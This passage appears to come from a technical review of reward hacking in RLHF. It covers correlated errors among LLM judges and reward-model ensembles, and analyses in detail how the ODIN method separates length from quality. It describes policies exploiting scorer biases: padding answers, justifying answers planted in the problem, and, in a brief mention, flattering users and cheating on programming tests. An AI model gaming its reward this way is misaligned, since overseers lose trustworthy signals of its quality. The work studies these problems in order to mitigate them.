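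Several studies have measured shared errors directly, mostly in language models that answer questions or act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on four tasks. In three of them, the judges decided how two sentences relate or which hypothesis best explains an observation, and the majority choice of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The fourth used RewardBench, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, much as a reward model does.

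| Task | Effective number of judges, out of 9 | Average error correlation | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 0.39 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 0.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 0.33 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 0.44 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were about as useful as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Item difficulty explains only a little of this overlap, since the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty.

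Some of the shared errors may arise because the judges interpret the labels differently from the annotators. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, about half the mistakes came from choosing "contradiction" too readily. If the judges define contradiction more loosely than the annotators do, every such case counts as a shared error. But this can't explain the result on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers and the highest correlation of the four.

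Kohli also estimates that a human panel has an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the language models. This comparison probably overstates the humans' advantage. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and takes their own majority answer as correct, so a mistake most of them make doesn't count as an error.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

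Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because test writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and a mistake in the answer key would mark two models wrong for giving the same correct answer. But these effects don't easily explain why some pairs of models agree far more than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

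Shared errors also arise between a judge and the model it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed probability that two models choose the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of zero means no more agreement than chance would produce.

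Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for those models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. If a policy resembles its scorer, some of its mistakes may earn undeserved reward from the start of training, before any search for exploits.

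### How correlated are trained reward models?

The judge studies don't directly measure trained reward models. Afrin and Shihab provide one of the few direct estimates. Their ensemble had four reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. Its effective size was 1.56 on responses from one small generator and 1.49 on those from another, which corresponds to average error correlations of about 0.52 and 0.56.

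These figures depend on a fifth reward model, from the Llama family, whose scores stood in for true quality, and noise in those scores looks like a shared error. Suppose the four members had independent errors with variance 1, and the fifth model's own error also had variance 1. Each member's measured error would then have variance 2, each pair would have covariance 1, and the correlation would be 0.5. The effective size would come out as

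$$\frac{4}{1+3\times0.5}=1.6,$$

even though the true value is 4. An estimate of 1.5 could therefore come largely from the measuring instrument. The bias can also go the other way, because an error that the fifth model shares with the members disappears from the measurement. When Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate reference models on open-ended prompts, their scores had a rank correlation of −0.21, so neither is a safe stand-in for the truth.

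Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement between reward models instead of error, which avoids relying on a noisy reference. When two 3-billion-parameter reward models each picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 26% of the time if they didn't. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time. Good reward models should often agree on the best summary, so these percentages include agreement on correct choices as well as shared errors.

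None of these measurements reliably shows how correlated reward models' errors are on the responses that matter most, which come from a policy already trained against those models. The nine judges in Kohli's study assessed fixed items that nobody had optimized, and an exploit that works on all nine judges could be rare among such items.

### Where shared errors come from

Reward models trained on the same preference data learn the same annotators' habits. The doubled length and the copying on TL;DR are consistent with this, since annotators slightly favoured both. In the reinforcement learning runs with the largest reward models, the evaluator trained on the preference data also detected less reward hacking than PaLM-2-Large, which was not trained on it. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate performance.

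Preference data from different annotators, or from annotators with different instructions, could help if their biases differ. Splitting one dataset among the ensemble members doesn't change who labelled it. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and others trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure its progress. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the halves produced some different errors. But a bias shared by the annotators would have influenced both models, so it would not show up as a difference between their scores.

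Pretraining is another source of shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues got better ensembles by varying the pretraining seed, and using separate corpora might make the members differ even more. The studies of judges suggest that using models from different developers removes only some of the shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. Developers may train on much of the same public text, but neither Kohli nor Kim and colleagues varied the training text separately, so its contribution is uncertain.

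Reward models can also extrapolate in the same way even when their training data contains no clear bias. Lists may be an example, since the annotators showed no obvious preference for them. Adding models trained from new seeds is unlikely to help if they all extend the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, methods that measure how far a response lies from the preference data, so that an unfamiliar response would count as uncertain even when all the scores agree. New comparisons that include long or list-heavy responses could also help, because the reward models would no longer have to extrapolate to them.

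Sometimes the task itself offers an easy route to a high score, even when every scorer is accurate. If each claim in a summary has an independent 95% chance of agreeing with the source, a summary with one claim is fully accurate 95% of the time and a summary with five claims only 77% of the time, so even a perfect judge of factual agreement would favour the shorter summary. This would fit the small gains from ensembles on XSum/NLI. In this case, it helps to have scorers that measure different things. A scorer for how much of the article a summary covers would penalise the missing facts, but another factuality scorer would not.

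Rentschler and Roberts give some evidence for changing the evaluator's question instead of the model. They trained policies on problems that included the correct answer, then tested them on problems that included a wrong one. Policies rewarded for correctness tended to justify whatever answer they found in the problem. When the evaluator instead judged whether the solution led logically to an answer, accuracy on this test exceeded 80%. They didn't report whether that reward would also collapse under much longer training.

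### Would more varied members solve the problem?

More variety should help with errors that differ between members, and pretrain ensembles outperform finetune ensembles, which supports this. Kohli calculates that halving the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective size of the nine-judge panel from 2.2 to 3.5. That would be a large gain, but the judges would still share much of their error.

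Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective size from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of that drop comes from having fewer judges, but seven judges with the original average correlation would still have had an effective size of about 2.09. The rest comes from the best judges tending to fail on the same items.

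Choosing more accurate scorers therefore tends to make their mistakes less varied. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the effect of accuracy was smaller, about 5 points, and the effect of sharing a company or an architecture was slightly larger. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A developer could add a weaker model that makes unusual mistakes, but it would also make more of them.

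A member that only partly resists an exploit won't stop it, even when the ensemble uses the minimum score. In the earlier length example, adding a member that gives 0.3 points per 100 characters would make the ensemble more varied, but extra length would still raise the minimum. Only a member that gave no credit for extra length, or penalized it, would stop the exploit. It is therefore much more useful for members to differ in whether they reward a feature at all than in how strongly they reward it.

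Rentschler and Roberts found that including the true answer in a single evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the problems worked better than adding three more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when 10% of the prompts included the true answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. They tested this on school mathematics, where true answers are available and easy to check. The method is harder to apply to a summary or an open-ended reply.

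## How does ODIN separate length from quality?

If every reward model in an ensemble favours long answers, combining their scores can't remove the preference. ODIN tackles the problem within a single reward model by training a length head that developers later discard. Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues, mainly from the University of Maryland and Nvidia, presented *ODIN* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

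### Two heads and one ranking loss

ODIN applies two weight vectors to the backbone's features $f(x,y)$, $W_Q$ for the quality head and $W_L$ for the length head, so each response gets two scores:

$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q\, f(x,y), \qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L\, f(x,y).$$

The heads that Ahmed and colleagues put on one backbone all learned to predict the same preferences, whereas ODIN's two heads have different jobs.

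The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Annotators record which response they prefer, but not how much of the preference came from length. ODIN adds the scores from its quality head and length head, so that each can account for part of the preference. If each head had its own ranking loss, the quality head would have to predict every choice alone, and it would learn to use length to do so. Adding the scores assumes that 100 extra tokens are worth the same number of points in a bad answer as in a good one.

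Strictly speaking, two heads don't give the reward model more capacity for ranking than one, although Chen and colleagues suggest they should. The summed score equals $(W_Q+W_L)f(x,y)$, which a single head could also compute. The advantage of two heads is that a developer can later keep one part of the score and drop the other.

### Why one of the two parts needs a label

The ranking loss doesn't determine how the reward is split between the two heads. Adding any function $h(x,y)$ to the quality score and subtracting it from the length score leaves their sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If $h$ is the whole length score, the quality head outputs the entire reward, including the preference for long answers. Errors shared by all members of an ensemble can't be detected from its scores for the same reason, since different combinations of true quality and shared error can produce the same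 scores.

Something other than the preferences therefore has to distinguish the heads. Chen and colleagues appeal to a 2019 result by Locatello and others, which shows that generative models can't learn to separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. A reward model isn't generative and has preference labels, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the swap with $h$ leads to the same difficulty.

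ODIN supervises every part of the reward except one. The reward has two parts, length and quality, so one label is enough, and the token count is exact and free. Quality doesn't have to be defined, because the quality head learns whatever helps predict the annotators' choices and doesn't conflict with the restrictions on length.

### The length loss

Write $\ell(y)$ for the number of tokens in a response. The length loss is

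$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell),$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across the responses in a batch:

$$\rho(r,\ell) = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(\ell_i-\bar \ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar \ell)^2}}.$$

The first term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero. Without the absolute value, training would push it towards −1, and the quality head would favour short answers. The second term makes the length head's score rise with length. At the lowest possible loss, −1, the length score is a linear function of the token count, so a quality score uncorrelated with length is also uncorrelated with the length score. Chen and colleagues take this lack of correlation as a sign that the heads haven't adapted to each other merely to lower the ranking loss.

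Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change their correlation with length. The length loss therefore makes the length score rise with length but doesn't set how steeply. The ranking loss determines how many points each extra 100 tokens adds. The sign of the second term is based on the assumption that annotators favour longer answers. If they favoured shorter ones, the ranking loss would push the length score to fall with length while the length loss pushed it to rise.

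A correlation estimated from a small sample of responses is noisy. Chen and colleagues trained on batches of 128 comparisons with eight GPUs. If the GPUs shared each batch equally, each one held 16 comparisons. In a sample of 16, a score unrelated to length has an average absolute correlation with length of about 0.21 by chance, compared with about 0.07 in a sample of 128. Chen and colleagues therefore collected the scores and lengths from all GPUs before computing the correlation. They acknowledge that perfect decorrelation is still hard to achieve with batches.

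ODIN also computes the length loss separately for the preferred and the rejected responses. The paper doesn't explain this choice, but it removes one source of correlation between quality scores and length. Preferred responses are longer on average and should get higher quality scores, so even a perfect quality head could show a correlation with length if the two groups were combined.

### Why not penalise a single head?

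A simpler design would keep one head and penalise its correlation with length, but this penalty would conflict with the ranking loss because length helps predict which response annotators choose. In ODIN's test data, the preferred response was the longer one in 66% of comparisons.

Suppose a model knows only which answer is longer, and gives that answer a lead of $\Delta$ points. If longer answers win a share $p$ of comparisons, the slope of the average ranking loss is

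$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}^R}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p.$$

With $p=2/3$ and no lead, the slope is $0.5-0.67=-0.17$, so training raises the scores of longer answers. Once the lead reaches $\log 2$, about 0.69 points, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is also $2/3$, so the slope is zero.

ODIN's length head can give longer answers this lead in score, so the ranking loss no longer pushes the quality head, on average, to favour them. This is why training needs the length head, even though nobody uses its score afterwards.

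### Keeping the heads apart

Chen and colleagues add an orthogonality loss, which is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular:

$$\mathcal{L}^O = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|.$$

Perpendicular weights don't guarantee uncorrelated scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the covariance of the two scores is $W_Q\Sigma W_L^{\top}$. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.5. The weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but the two scores are just the two features, so they also have a correlation of 0.5. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues finetune the whole backbone and expect training on the other losses to produce features in which length and quality lie in perpendicular directions.

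Training could also reduce the extra losses by shrinking $W_Q$ to zero. The quality head would then give every response the same score, which has no relation to length, and the orthogonality loss would be zero. The length head would do all the ranking. The orthogonality loss creates most of the pressure towards this collapse, because halving $W_Q$ halves that loss but doesn't change the correlation with length.

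Chen and colleagues prevent the collapse with weight normalization, which represents a vector's direction separately from its size:

$$W = g\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

This rules out a zero vector only if the size $g$ is fixed, because a trainable $g$ could shrink to zero. Even with $g$ fixed, the backbone could produce features that hardly vary in the direction of $W_Q$. The ranking loss discourages this because length alone predicts only about two thirds of the choices, and the quality head is needed to predict more of them.

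### The full loss and the training loop

The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^R + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^L(x,y_w) + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^L(x,y_l) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^O.$$

Chen and colleagues set both coefficients to 1 and report that this worked reasonably well without much tuning. With these values, the four terms simply add up:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^R + \mathcal{L}^L(x,y_w) + \mathcal{L}^L(x,y_l) + \mathcal{L}^O.$$

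The length terms have a lot of weight in the total loss. A model that scores all responses equally has a ranking loss of 0.69, so better ranking can lower the total loss by at most 0.69. If neither head's scores correlate with length at the start, the two length losses can lower it by 2.

The following sketch shows one training step, with the size of both weight vectors fixed at 1.

```
for each batch of comparisons (x, y_w, y_l):
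    W_Q = v_Q / norm(v_Q)
    W_L = v_L / norm(v_L)

    for y in (y_w, y_l):                  # preferred, then rejected
        f      = backbone(x, y)
        q[y]   = dot(W_Q, f)              # quality scores
        s[y]   = dot(W_L, f)              # length scores
        len[y] = number_of_tokens(y)
    gather q, s and len from all GPUs

    ranking = mean(-log(sigmoid(q[y_w] + s[y_w] - q[y_l] - s[y_l])))
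    length  = abs(corr(q[y_w], len[y_w])) - corr(s[y_w], len[y_w])
            + abs(corr(q[y_l], len[y_l])) - corr(s[y_l], len[y_l])
    orthog  = abs(dot(W_Q, W_L))

    update backbone, v_Q and v_L to reduce ranking + length + orthog

reward for training the policy: dot(W_Q, backbone(x, y))
```

Policy training uses only the quality score. As with an ordinary reward model, each response needs one pass through the model, and the developer has no extra setting to tune.

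Chen and colleagues contrast this with subtracting a fixed penalty for each token during policy training. To cancel the effect of length exactly, the penalty would have to match the covariance between reward and length, which changes as the policy's responses change. ODIN avoids adjusting a penalty during training, but its length loss applies only to the preference data, so changes in the policy's responses can affect it too.

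### What zero correlation guarantees

A batch of four responses is enough to show the limits of the length loss. For simplicity, all four belong to the same group.

| Length in tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Length minus its mean (250) | −150 | −50 | 50 | 150 |
| Score minus its mean (0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the last two rows | −75 | 25 | −25 | 75 |

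The products add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. If the length head scores the same responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, its correlation with length is 1. The length loss is then at its minimum of −1, even though a response's length still determines its quality score.

Zero correlation means that the best straight-line prediction of the quality score from length is flat over this batch. But a policy that writes 300-token answers can still gain a point by padding them to 400 tokens. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, which Chen and colleagues also report for their reward models, are zero for this batch too, so they would not reveal the problem.

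*RRM* (2024), which proposes a causal model of biases in reward training, describes ODIN as a special case in which length is the only known bias. In that framework, ODIN's separation of quality from length is necessary for the two to be independent, but the batch shows that it isn't sufficient.

The guarantee also applies only to the responses used to compute the correlation. A parabola through the four points gives a score of 3 at 500 tokens and 6 at 600. If the policy's answers later range from 300 to 600 tokens, their scores are 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the correlation with length is 0.98, even though the reward function hasn't changed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general point that a reward's measured reliance on a feature depends on the distribution of responses as well as on the reward model.

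The U-shaped score is an invented example, and real length bias seems to have a different shape. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. They criticise ODIN for assuming a straight-line relationship between length and score.

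A simplified version of their curve shows what a straight-line correction could leave behind. Suppose length alone adds 0, 2, 3 and 3 points to responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. The best-fitting line rises by one point per 100 tokens, and subtracting it leaves −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. This is the pattern in the example batch with the signs reversed. The remaining bias favours medium-length answers, which is less worrying than a reward for endless padding. ODIN doesn't literally subtract a line, so its quality head could learn a different curve, but the length loss would do nothing to remove this one.

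### Correlation across prompts and within them

The second gap is that the length loss measures correlation across responses to many different prompts, while the ranking loss compares only answers to the same prompt. Each comparison puts one answer in the preferred group and the other in the rejected group, so a single correlation rarely includes two answers to the same prompt.

The pooled covariance between score and length has two parts:

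$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x],\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\big).$$

The first part is positive when longer answers to the same prompt get higher scores, which a policy can exploit. The second part is positive when prompts that attract longer answers also have higher average scores. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves the ranking loss and the first part unchanged but can change the second part. A negative second part can therefore cancel a positive first part. Lamparth and colleagues derive a similar split for a reward's pooled reliance on any feature.

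Four comparisons show how this could happen in ODIN.

| Prompt | Shorter answer: tokens, quality score | Longer answer: tokens, quality score | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 0 | 200, 1 | Longer |
| B | 100, 0 | 200, 1 | Shorter |
| C | 300, −0.5 | 400, 0.5 | Longer |
| D | 300, −0.5 | 400, 0.5 | Shorter |

The correlation between length and quality score is zero among the four preferred answers and among the four rejected ones, so the length loss does not penalise the quality head. But on every prompt, the longer answer scores one point more than the shorter one. If the scores for C and D were half a point higher, matching those for A and B, the correlation in each group would be 0.45. Lowering those scores by half a point removes the correlation without changing the ranking loss or the policy's incentive to write longer answers.

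The length head doesn't rule this out. Suppose it gives one point per 100 tokens and the quality head gives nothing for length. Now suppose instead that each head gives half a point per 100 tokens, and the quality head also adds constants, one per prompt, that keep its pooled correlation with length at zero. For any two answers to the same prompt, the summed scores differ by the same amount in both cases, so the ranking loss is the same. The length head's correlation with length is 1 in both cases, so the length loss is the same too. The orthogonality loss can also be zero in both cases if the backbone provides suitable features. The full loss is then equal for the two arrangements, although only the second rewards the policy for longer answers.

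This argument shows what the loss permits, not what ODIN's reward models learn. The second arrangement requires scores that depend on the usual length of answers to each prompt. A language model can probably estimate that length from the prompt, but the first arrangement may be easier to learn.

Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem in another method that corrects a reward model's scores for length after training. Across five reward models, it lowered the average absolute pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But within prompts, the four most advanced models ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five models ended with positive within-prompt correlations, which were larger than before for the same four models. The experiment didn't include ODIN, but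 it shows that a reward model can have a substantial length bias within prompts even when its pooled correlation is near zero.

A developer can check for this by sampling several answers to each prompt and computing the correlation within each set. Singhal and colleagues did this with sets of eight answers and averaged the correlations. The same calculation gives a correlation of 1 in the four-comparison example.

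Developers could also base the length loss on within-prompt differences by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before computing the correlation. Lamparth and colleagues define a measure of reliance that works this way and isn't affected by the free constants. As a training loss, it would be more likely to remove real quality. If annotators preferred the longer answer to a prompt because it contained more useful information, the loss would discourage the quality head from rewarding that information.

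## How well does ODIN work, and what does it leave exploitable?

In its developers' tests, ODIN removed nearly all of the measured correlation between a response's score and its length. Policies trained with it beat policies trained with an ordinary reward model at the same average length. But the quality head still scores the longer answer higher more often than the annotators preferred it. In a later benchmark, policies trained with ODIN still flattered users and cheated on programming tests.

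### What changed in the reward model

Chen and colleagues initialized both the policy and the reward models from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The preferences came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The researchers used every pair of ranked responses to each prompt, which gave 22,065 training examples. They trained an ordinary reward model and ODIN on this data for three epochs, tried three learning rates for each, and kept the versions with the highest validation accuracy.

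| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN without orthogonality loss | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Rank correlations with length | 0.34 to 0.42 | −0.05 to −0.04 | 0.006 to 0.008 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer shorter | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

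The second row combines Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients. Kendall's is normally closer to zero, but the paper reports it as the larger of the two for the ordinary reward model, so the columns may be in the wrong order.

The length loss removed most of the correlation between reward and response length. Adding the orthogonality loss moved the Pearson correlation only from −0.05 to −0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, though Chen and colleagues found that it led to better policies.

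The ODIN paper concludes from the small drop in overall accuracy that the quality head makes better use of a response's content. The last two rows partly support this. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model that always chose the longer answer would be right every time the annotators preferred the longer one, so lower accuracy on those pairs can mean less reliance on length. ODIN's accuracy fell 4.4 points on those pairs and rose 6.1 on the others. Even so, when the annotators preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them less than half the time.

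### The quality head still prefers longer answers

The same figures show how often each reward model prefers the longer answer. The annotators preferred it in 66% of the test pairs. A reward model chooses it when it is right about those pairs and when it is wrong about the other 34%. For ODIN, this gives

$$0.66\times0.824 + 0.34\times(1-0.454) \approx 0.73.$$

Chen and colleagues do not report this 73%, which is calculated from the published figures. The same calculation gives 78% for the ordinary reward model and 74% for ODIN without the orthogonality loss. The ordinary model therefore chose the longer answer 12 percentage points more often than the annotators did, and ODIN reduced that gap by about 5 points.

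Weighting ODIN's accuracies on the two kinds of pair in the same way gives 69.8% overall, close to the reported 69.2%. Chen and colleagues state that the 69.2% comes from the quality head alone, so the two accuracies probably do too.

The annotators' 66% preference for longer answers may be too lenient a standard. A reward model that was 69.2% accurate both when annotators preferred the longer answer and when they preferred the shorter one would choose the longer answer only 56% of the time, because mistakes unrelated to length pull the share towards 50%. But preferring longer answers isn't always an error. If the longer answer were always slightly better and annotators noticed this two times out of three, a perfect scorer would choose it every time. The calculation shows that a preference for length remains, but not how much of it is unjustified.

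Two explanations could reconcile this preference with a correlation of −0.03. One is that a correlation pooled across prompts can be near zero even when the quality head favours longer answers to the same prompt. The other is that the head might often score longer answers slightly higher but occasionally score shorter ones much higher. The second is less worrying, because extra length would then add little or no reward on average. Chen and colleagues don't report the within-prompt correlations that would help to distinguish the two.

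ReMax, one of the two algorithms in the experiments, responds directly to score differences within a prompt. It is a simpler alternative to PPO that needs no value network, and it maximizes the average of

$$\big[\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,\bar y)\big]\,\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward after the KL penalty, and $\bar y$ is the response the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. Any reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels inside the brackets, but a preference for longer answers doesn't.

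### Comparing policies at the same length

Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO and ReMax on 7,494 prompts, then tested them on 300 open-ended prompts from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen instructions. For each prompt, GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answer with the original Vicuna-7B's. It rated each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and an answer counted as the winner only if it won both ratings or won one and tied the other.

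The researchers summarized the results as a win score:

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100\times\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{prompts}}.$$

A policy with 135 wins, 105 ties and 60 losses scores 75. A score of 50 means equal wins and losses. Scores can range from −50 to 150, so they aren't percentages.

GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and Chen and colleagues instructed it to consider the level of detail, so a policy could raise its win score just by writing more. To allow for this, they plotted each policy's win score against its average length and compared the methods' Pareto fronts. A policy is on its method's front if no other policy from that method scores higher with shorter answers. A method with a higher front gets better scores at the same length.

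With both PPO and ReMax, ODIN's Pareto front was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length of 210 tokens or more. Chen and colleagues give less weight to averages below 210 because the original Vicuna-7B averaged 220 tokens, and they think shorter averages may indicate poor answers.

The win scores are noisy, with a standard error of about 5 points each on 300 prompts, and choosing the best of many policies tends to favour ones that scored well by chance. But that probably doesn't explain ODIN's advantage, because the researchers tried more settings with the ordinary reward model, so the ordinary model had more chances of a high score by luck.

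Matching average lengths also doesn't completely remove the judge's bias. Two policies can have the same average length even if one gives its long answers mainly on prompts where detail raises GPT-4's scores most. That policy might be adding detail where it is useful, or it might be exploiting the judge's bias.

### Clipping and length penalties as rivals

ODIN's main competitors kept the ordinary reward model and changed how training used its score. Reward clipping limits the score to a range from $-c$ to $c$, so the policy gains nothing by pushing it any higher. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ for each token:

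$$r_{\text{clip}} = \min\big(\max(r,-c),\,c\big), \qquad r_{\text{penalty}} = r-\alpha\,\ell(y).$$

Chen and colleagues tuned these methods along with the usual training settings. They tried up to 324 combinations for PPO alone, and each run took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They compared ODIN with the best results from all of these runs, so its lead is more convincing than a win over an untuned baseline.

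Clipping rewards helped when the threshold was right. With ReMax, a threshold of 1 held back learning because better answers could no longer earn a higher reward. A stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter but also lowered the win score. More cautious PPO updates raised the Pareto front by about 2.5 points without clipping, but their effect was irregular with it. The researchers found no simple rule for choosing the settings.

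With both algorithms, the length penalty improved the Pareto front less than ODIN did. But the largest penalty in the search was 0.001 points per token, so 100 extra tokens lowered the score by only 0.1 points. The clipping thresholds ranged from 1 to 8 points, which suggests that scores varied by far more than 0.1 points. A stronger penalty might have come closer to matching ODIN.

The researchers chose one pair of answers to illustrate the difference in style. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, a policy trained with ODIN replied in 18 tokens that the claim was wrong and the sum is 8. A policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty made the same correction in 69 tokens, including a repetition and an offer of further help.

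### Student raters and standard benchmarks

Eight college students compared policies trained with ODIN to policies trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty. There were five comparisons, three for ReMax (at average lengths of about 230, 245 and 260 tokens) and two for PPO (at about 230 and 240). The students preferred ODIN's policies in all five, and by the widest margin at 260 tokens.

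This is useful evidence because the students didn't share GPT-4's particular biases. But they had instructions to value brevity and directness, which may have favoured ODIN on individual prompts even though the average lengths matched. The study was also small, with 60 prompts per comparison, so the difference between the win and loss shares has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points.

The reported numbers aren't quite consistent either. Eight raters with 90 samples each produce 720 ratings, but three ratings for each of 60 prompts in five comparisons would require 900 ratings.

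Chen and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the policy's other abilities. For each average length, the table lists the score in percent with ODIN, then with the ordinary reward model.

| Benchmark | Vicuna-7B | 230 tokens | 245 tokens | 260 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 36.92 | 37.07 / 36.94 | 37.09 / 36.70 | 37.10 / 37.55 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 29.02 | 29.05 / 28.70 | 29.10 / 28.91 | 28.94 / 28.27 |
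| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.81 | 49.86 / 49.85 | 49.83 / 49.74 | 49.87 / 49.96 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 32.68 | 34.64 / 33.90 | 34.67 / 33.89 | 34.63 / 33.66 |

*ODIN* presents this as an advantage at every length, but at 260 tokens the policy trained with the ordinary reward model did better on BBH and MMLU. Most of the differences are tiny. Even on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, ODIN's lead at 230 tokens amounts to about six more correct answers. The table is good evidence that ODIN didn't harm the policy's general abilities, but weak evidence that it improved them.

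### How ODIN fared in later comparisons

All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one preference dataset. Chen and colleagues tested ODIN only on length and left other kinds of reward hacking to future work. Other researchers have since used ODIN as a baseline for newer models, but always when proposing their own methods.

*RRM*, which shares an author, Lichang Chen, with ODIN, used Gemma-2-9B and about 700,000 preference pairs. It trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses instead of numerical rewards. For each prompt, the policy wrote five responses, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The table compares three of the resulting policies on AlpacaEval-2 (first three rows) and MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions (last row).

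| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 2,416 | 1,559 | 1,723 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 41.1% | 37.1% | 43.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 33.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.27 | 8.39 | 8.31 |

Training with ODIN produced answers 35% shorter than training with the ordinary reward model. The policy learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the quality head must have rewarded length less than the ordinary model did. This is reassuring after the 73% calculation, although it concerns a different model and dataset.

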